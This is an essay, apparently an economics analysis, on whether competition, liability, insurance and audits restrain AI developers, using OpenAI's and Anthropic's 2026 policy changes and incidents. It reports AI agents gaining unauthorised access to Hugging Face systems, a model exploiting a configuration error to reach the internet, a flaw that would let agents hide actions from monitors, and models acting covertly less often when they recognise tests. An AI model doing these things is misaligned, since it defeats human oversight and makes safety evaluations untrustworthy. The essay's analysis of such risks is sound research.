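Economists can't yet study AI companies the way Rose studied airlines, because there are few AI companies and they have sold powerful models for only a few years. But two leading developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Both have rewritten those policies with their rivals in mind. OpenAI also had serious security incidents in 2026, so we can see what it did when safety and speed conflicted, and whether it lost business.

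### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

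OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a second model that is no better for their purposes adds little risk. The argument doesn't apply to misalignment, because each misaligned system is a separate source of danger. If one company's system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a second company lowers its standards until its system is equally risky, the chance of at least one disaster roughly doubles.

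OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for lowering its safeguards are met, and it would decide just after a rival had released a competing product. This permission is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered them.

### Shorter safety reviews

According to The Decoder, the new framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Hill and Stein's model of scientific races predicts this kind of shortening.

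OpenAI gives a different reason for changing how it tests. It says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that keep up, and experts still examine some questions in depth. A shorter review might therefore be just as thorough, but to find out we would need to know how many serious faults each kind of review misses. If a long review catches 90% of them and a short one catches 80%, the short one misses twice as many.

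Anthropic has faced the same problem. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

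Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with narrower ones. The table's first three rows summarise the commitments about competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
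| Every competitor with such a model can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Yes, until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close and at least one competitor may be careless | No |

A close race against a careless rival is also where we would expect the most pressure to cut corners. Even if all its rivals were careful, Anthropic would need strong evidence of that before the second promise applied. If it had three close competitors and an independent 70% chance of getting such evidence about each, its chance of getting it for all three would be only about one in three.

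Anthropic argues mainly that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

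Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It says its capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic adds that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that some of the security it might need was beyond any single company. It cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

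Competition does not explain the whole change, because a monopolist would also have had trouble with ambiguous tests and state hackers. But Anthropic's new policy is unusually direct evidence that competition matters. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if the company is well ahead, but not if a careless rival is close behind.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free under the policy to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but rivals, customers and employees can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

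### Competing to be safer

Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies copied each other's safeguards. It says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version in 2023, and some companies introduced comparable filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it introduced its own stricter protections in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

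We would expect this if safety were cheap and companies wanted to look responsible. We can learn little from it about expensive safeguards, which are the ones Anthropic stopped promising to adopt on its own.

Version 3.0 also added some accountability by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review it publicly. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has had to approve them. This is somewhat better than letting a company choose its auditor alone, as factories in Gujarat did, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

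### OpenAI stops training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Its largest planned run remained on hold after that. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because models become riskier to develop and test internally as they grow more capable.

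OpenAI reported that the new precautions caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

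METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, a long time in a market growing this fast. OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose by about 50% in the third quarter. If new models produced all of that growth, releasing each one 25 days later would have made revenue at any given time about a tenth lower. The lost revenue was probably smaller, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and the August pause covered only some of its training.

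The pauses are evidence against the idea that a company in a close race cannot stop. OpenAI slowed down for a few weeks, although Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

However, OpenAI stopped after its agents had reached systems they should not have, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company can respond quickly to failures and still have spent too little on preventing them. The pauses make failures more expensive for OpenAI, much as a shutdown does for the owner of a nuclear reactor, but only when OpenAI notices the failures.

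### Did customers leave?

There is little sign that OpenAI lost much business after the Hugging Face incident. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in July–September, the quarter of the incident. About 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The number of paying users had risen, but the report gives no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether growth slowed after July.

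The table compares the two companies before and after the incident.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | About $6.7 billion, April–June (implied by the growth rate; unnamed sources) | About $10 billion, July–September (unnamed sources) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | About $11.6 billion, April–June | $16.96 billion, July–September |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion, March | $1.25 trillion, November (unnamed sources) |
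| Anthropic's valuation | $965 billion, May (press reports) | $1.5 trillion, November |

Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure.

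OpenAI's figures are also hard to reconcile. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, but at the start of October, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put its revenue near $70 billion. The $70 billion may be an annual rate based on the most recent sales, which would be higher in a growing company, but growth of 50% a quarter would not explain so large a gap.

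Anthropic grew by 47% that summer and OpenAI by about 50%. If many customers had left OpenAI for Anthropic, its main competitor, we would expect Anthropic to have grown much faster than OpenAI. Anthropic had grown far faster in the previous quarter, when its revenue more than doubled from $4.73 billion.

This comparison could easily miss a moderate loss. If OpenAI had lost 10–15% of one month's revenue, the same share as the passengers airlines lost after a crash in Borenstein and Zimmerman's study, the loss would have been roughly $300–500 million. Without the incident, its revenue would then have grown by 55–57% instead of 50%, and nobody knows its expected growth precisely enough to detect that difference. News about OpenAI's agents might also have put some customers off AI agents in general, including Anthropic's.

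Customers had little reason to leave, because the incident harmed Hugging Face rather than people using ChatGPT. An agent that is dangerous to outsiders may be just as useful as a safe one to the person paying for it. We can therefore infer little from strong sales about how customers would react to a model that harmed them.

### Did investors mind?

Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI received the first part of a new investment in November, at a valuation 47% above the one in March. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced the March valuation but had not confirmed the new one, and that nobody had established whether the two were measured the same way.

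OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then reduced its target to $15–20 billion. Nairametrics attributes the reduction to worries about how much AI companies were spending on infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident probably doesn't explain the lower valuation, because it was already public when OpenAI was seeking the $1.4 trillion valuation. Later news, such as the September incident, might have contributed.

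Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between May and its share sale in November, although the later figure includes stock options and the earlier one may not. CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company in September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Growth that fast could have hidden a discount of tens of billions of dollars for safety risks.

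An event study would be a better test, but neither company had publicly traded shares in July. A private company's value becomes known only when it raises money, and OpenAI's two valuations are more than seven months apart. On 19 November, Anthropic became the first large AI model developer to list its shares.

Anthropic's first few days of trading suggest that even a listed AI company will be hard to study. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $82 by 24 November, just below their $83 IPO price, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Investors quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) blamed the market rather than the company. A share price that can drop 10% in a day for other reasons would hide a fall as small as an airline's after a crash.

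### Studies of AI incidents

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) finds that the shares of five American banks and financial firms fell by an average of 21% after incidents involving AI, far more than after a plane crash or a drug recall. With only five firms, the average could depend almost entirely on one of them. If four had lost 1% and the fifth had lost all its value, the average would be about 21%. The firms with incidents were also closer to bankruptcy than others, so their shares may have been falling for other reasons.

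Event studies of AI companies have a further problem. Researchers usually compare a firm's shares with those of its industry, but an incident at one firm can also move its rivals' shares. Suppose a developer's shares fall by 4% after an incident. If its rivals' shares rise by 2% because investors expect them to win its customers, the developer seems to have lost 6%. If its rivals' shares fall by 3% because investors fear new rules for everyone, it seems to have lost only 1%. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that such effects can exaggerate or hide the real impact. It adds that news about AI can move the shares of companies in other industries, such as publishing and legal software.

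A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), matched 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. The filings covered system failures far more often than harm to society. Reporting of a harm seemed to catch up with the incidents only where someone could hold the company to account for it. The study does not show whether the incidents missing from the filings had hurt the companies. But the pattern is what we would expect if companies mainly watch for risks to themselves, and harm to third parties often isn't a risk to the company.

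### Was competition responsible?

It is hard to prove from this record that commercial pressure weakened the companies' promises, or that conscience made OpenAI stop training. OpenAI and Anthropic faced much the same competition at the same time, so there is no similar company without rivals to compare them with. Their models were also becoming more capable, and a monopolist that gave equally capable agents the same access might have had the same incidents.

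The companies' explanations are useful but not neutral. A developer that wants to drop a burdensome promise can blame careless rivals. One whose agents have broken into another company has good reasons to stop training even if it cares only about lawsuits, regulators and its own security. Anthropic's policy change and OpenAI's pauses also followed different events, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept Anthropic's old pledge or whether Anthropic would have paused after the same incident.

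We also can't see most of the decisions that matter. Companies announce new policies and halted training runs, but they rarely disclose a test they decided to skip. If competition mainly affects smaller decisions like these, as it may have in the work on the 737 MAX, AI companies' published commitments could stay the same while their products became less safe.

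## Which conditions that restrain firms are missing for AI misalignment?

The record of two developers is too short to show how competition affects AI safety, but we can check whether the conditions that restrain firms in older industries also exist for AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, made an early attempt at this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They name three main reasons for a company to make its product safe: customers pay less for unsafe products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set rules. If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm a product would do, companies would spend the right amount on safety.

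Askell and her colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that customers, courts and regulators together make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected all three to be weaker for AI.

Which conditions are missing depends on the kind of misalignment. Users notice everyday misbehaviour, such as a coding assistant claiming to have run a test it never ran. Hidden misalignment appears only later or outside tests. For example, a model might follow instructions when its developer is likely to be checking and pursue another aim otherwise.

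| Condition | Airlines | Hospitals | AI: everyday misbehaviour | AI: hidden misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can see and trace failures | Crashes, but rarely poor maintenance | Partly, through death rates | Usually | Not reliably |
| Buyers bear the harm | Mostly | Yes, though others often pay the bill | Mostly | Often not |
| The firm survives to be punished | Usually | Usually | Usually | Not after the worst disasters |
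| The firm can pay for the harm | Mostly, through insurance | Usually | Usually | Not after the worst disasters |
| Insurers can price the risk | Yes, mainly for the whole industry | Probably | Probably | Not yet |
| A regulator has standards to enforce | Yes | Yes | Partly | No reliable test |
| Small failures give warning | Often | Often | Yes | Uncertain |

### Can anyone see the failure?

A programmer whose AI assistant deletes the wrong file usually finds out quickly. But even the model's developer may not know why it misbehaved or when it will do so again because, as Askell and colleagues point out, neural networks are difficult to interpret and nobody can test every possible input.

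Developers rely heavily on tests to find hidden misalignment, but tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in them as in ordinary use. Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

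In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from users. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common.

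The fall to 0.4% may therefore overstate the improvement. Suppose a trained model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 2% of the rest. It would act covertly in 0.4% of all tests. In ordinary use, if it never mistook a task for a test, the rate would be 2%, five times as high.

Developers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally from what it puts into words. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark of how well the most advanced models recognise tests. If developers can measure this ability, they can at least judge how far to trust their other test results.

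Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in tests, but only because the company had designed them to. A model could learn to behave this way without anyone at the developer intending it, so an honest developer could unknowingly sell a model with this fault.

### What buyers already pay for

Optimists can reply that developers need no outside pressure to work on alignment, because unreliable systems sell badly. A business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions or lies about what it has done. A developer whose agents follow instructions better than its rivals' agents should win customers, so competition makes alignment more valuable.

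There is good evidence for this argument. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train a language model to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times as large that lacked this training. Developers have since invested heavily in such training. Askell and colleagues add that employees and investors often care about the effects of their products for reasons other than profit, which also pushes companies towards safety.

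Buyers also bear much of the harm from everyday misbehaviour. If a company's AI agent deletes its customer records, the company bears the loss and can change suppliers. This is close to the case where theory predicts that competition improves quality, because buyers notice the fault and respond to it.

Buyers can only pay for what they observe. If two models have behaved equally well for a year, they will sell for the same price even if one would sabotage its developer's safety research given the chance. A developer that spends $100 million on making its agents finish more tasks can show customers the result. If it spends the same amount on halving the chance of hidden sabotage, customers see no change and cannot check a claim that the risk has fallen.

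The optimists' best answer is that the two kinds of misalignment may have the same causes. If lying about a software test and concealing a dangerous aim both come from the same flaws in training, a developer that removes the first for commercial reasons will also reduce the second. If they have different causes, or if training mainly teaches a model to avoid being caught, commercial pressure could make models seem increasingly trustworthy without making them safe. Apollo's results are compatible with both possibilities being partly true. How much we can rely on the market depends largely on this question, which hasn't been settled.

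Customers may also care too little about a danger they know about, because much of the harm would fall on other people. If a disaster cost each of the world's 8 billion people an average of $1,000, a developer's 100 million customers would bear about 1.25% of the total, assuming they suffered no more than anyone else. Even customers who fear the disaster gain little by switching to a safer model. Airline passengers can avoid a dangerous airline's risk by flying with another, but a dangerous AI model threatens former customers just as much while other people keep using it.

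### A company that cannot pay

After an everyday failure, the developer is still in business and has future sales to protect, which may not be true after the worst failures. Askell and colleagues worry that a company might expect its next system to put it years ahead of everyone else, and would then care less about what present customers think, like a firm close to its last sale. They regard such a sudden jump in AI capability as speculative.

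Liability has a similar limit, because a large enough disaster would leave any developer unable to pay the damages. A company has no extra financial reason to prevent disasters larger than the one that would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the developer would owe $10 trillion, almost seven times Anthropic's valuation when it listed its shares.

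Weil proposes that when a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe, the company should pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the actual harm. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer can pay at most $500 billion, and each year its system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million of it, leaving $950 million uncovered. If the same fault also has a 5% chance each year of causing a small accident, a court could make up the difference by charging $950 million / 0.05 = $19 billion in punitive damages for each small accident.

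The proposal works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a small accident were only 0.1%, the punitive damages would have to be $950 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. If the fault caused no small accidents, there would be no lawsuit in which a court could award them.

In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil recognises another weakness, which is that developers might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer could, for example, block the one command its agents had misused without fixing the underlying fault. Weil would therefore set damages much higher for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but a court would need to estimate the probability of an event that has never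 happened and how much each precaution reduces it, and experts disagree about both.

Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the core problem directly. His case is strong for accidents that a company can pay for, because the company can look for the cheapest precautions itself without waiting for a regulator to find them. But courts would struggle as much as regulators to tell which precautions work against hidden misalignment.

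### What can victims claim?

The law on everyday failures is becoming stricter in Europe. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that software includes AI systems and cloud services, and that victims don't have to prove carelessness. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them.

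The directive makes this easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that a fault arose after the sale if the fault came from a software update under its control.

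However, several limits matter for misalignment:

- Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, or the loss of property or data that they don't use exclusively for work (for property) or at all for work (for data). Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover losses from an intrusion like the one in July.
- A developer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. This could exclude a model that causes harm during testing.
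- A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control.

The exemption for undiscoverable defects could protect a developer whose model passed every known test and later turned out to be misaligned. It covers only defects that science could not have discovered, so a developer cannot excuse itself by choosing not to look. But the exemption gives companies a reason not to invent and publish better tests for hidden misalignment, because a published test makes it harder for a company and its rivals to claim that such faults are undiscoverable.

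The directive allows, but doesn't require, governments to compensate victims through special schemes if the company is insolvent. It also leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where those apply. AI has no comparable arrangement for disasters that cost more than a company can pay.

The new rules may also take effect unevenly. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the required national law, though other member states had published drafts. Britain is further behind. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating AI systems as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

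The European Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but formally withdrew it in 2025, leaving most other claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The AI incidents of 2026 have revived the debate about liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) discusses who should be responsible for harm during testing, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring liability rules back.

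### Would insurers do better?

An insurer that charges careless companies more can give them a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt. Harvard College (2026) describes a newer version of Weil's plan, in which developers would have to buy more liability insurance as their models acquired more dangerous capabilities. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk, so it would have a better reason to be strict than an auditor that wants to keep a client.

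Insurers could probably learn to price everyday failures. If thousands of businesses use similar agents, some businesses will make claims each year, and insurers can use those claims to compare developers. But they might still set premiums mainly by the whole industry's record, as airline insurers usually do.

Insurers can learn almost nothing from past claims about the risk of rare disasters. If ten developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, an insurer would have an 82% chance of seeing no disasters over twenty years. If the risk were five times as high, it would still have a 37% chance of seeing none. The insurer therefore could not learn the right premium from experience. To set one by inspecting the models, it would need reliable tests, which even the developers lack.

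Insurers also have limited money. Askell and colleagues note that some harm may be too large for any company or insurer to cover. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has the same reason as the developer to ignore how bad the catastrophe might be. Compulsory insurance would therefore make liability work for a wider range of accidents, but not for the worst ones.

### Standards and auditors

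The FAA can ground aircraft and enforces detailed rules on maintenance and training. AI regulators have far fewer such powers and rules. Askell and colleagues warned that a regulator that cannot measure how dangerous a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Several states have passed their own laws. For example, a 2025 California law requires certain developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

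California's newer laws regulate AI auditors but do not require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register and meet rules on independence, and auditors can also apply for a government credential. If someone sues a developer, its having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Newsom has also asked for advice on stronger measures, including placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

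Illinois goes further by requiring developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks.

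The audit also checks whether the developer follows the safety policy that the law requires it to write. The law specifies which subjects the policy must cover but lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable, so an auditor could correctly report that a company had followed a weak policy. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the requirement, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). This complaint is also a reason to develop standards.

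The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Anthropic's revenue from July to September averaged about $7.7 million an hour, more than twice the largest fine. The publicity might cost a company more than the fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They may have done so because complying costs them little, but their support also fits Askell and colleagues' view that developers want more safety than they can afford to provide alone. A rule that binds every rival lets each company spend more on safety without falling behind.

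Congress could still override these state laws, but attempts to do so had not produced a statute by late November (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about risk. One of its sponsors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

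### Can developers learn from small failures?

Airlines have become safer partly by learning from accidents, most of which kill nobody. AI developers can learn from their models' everyday misbehaviour in the same way, and much faster, because millions of people use the models.

Even a long record without failures may not be reassuring for a model that handles 100 million tasks a day. If the model completes a million test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 300 serious failures a day. This calculation assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

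Hidden misalignment may or may not produce small warnings before a large failure. The intrusion at Hugging Face was one such warning. A model that was worse at judging when it could get away with something would probably reveal itself early, but a more capable one might not, so the largest failure could come first. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor strategy when the harm might be irreversible.

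Developers could learn more from one another's warnings if they had to share them. The Illinois bill requires a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if it learns that a model has deceived it to get around its controls. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, once a year from 2029. A rival whose model had the same fault might wait more than a year to hear of it, and the summary might be too vague to help it find the fault.
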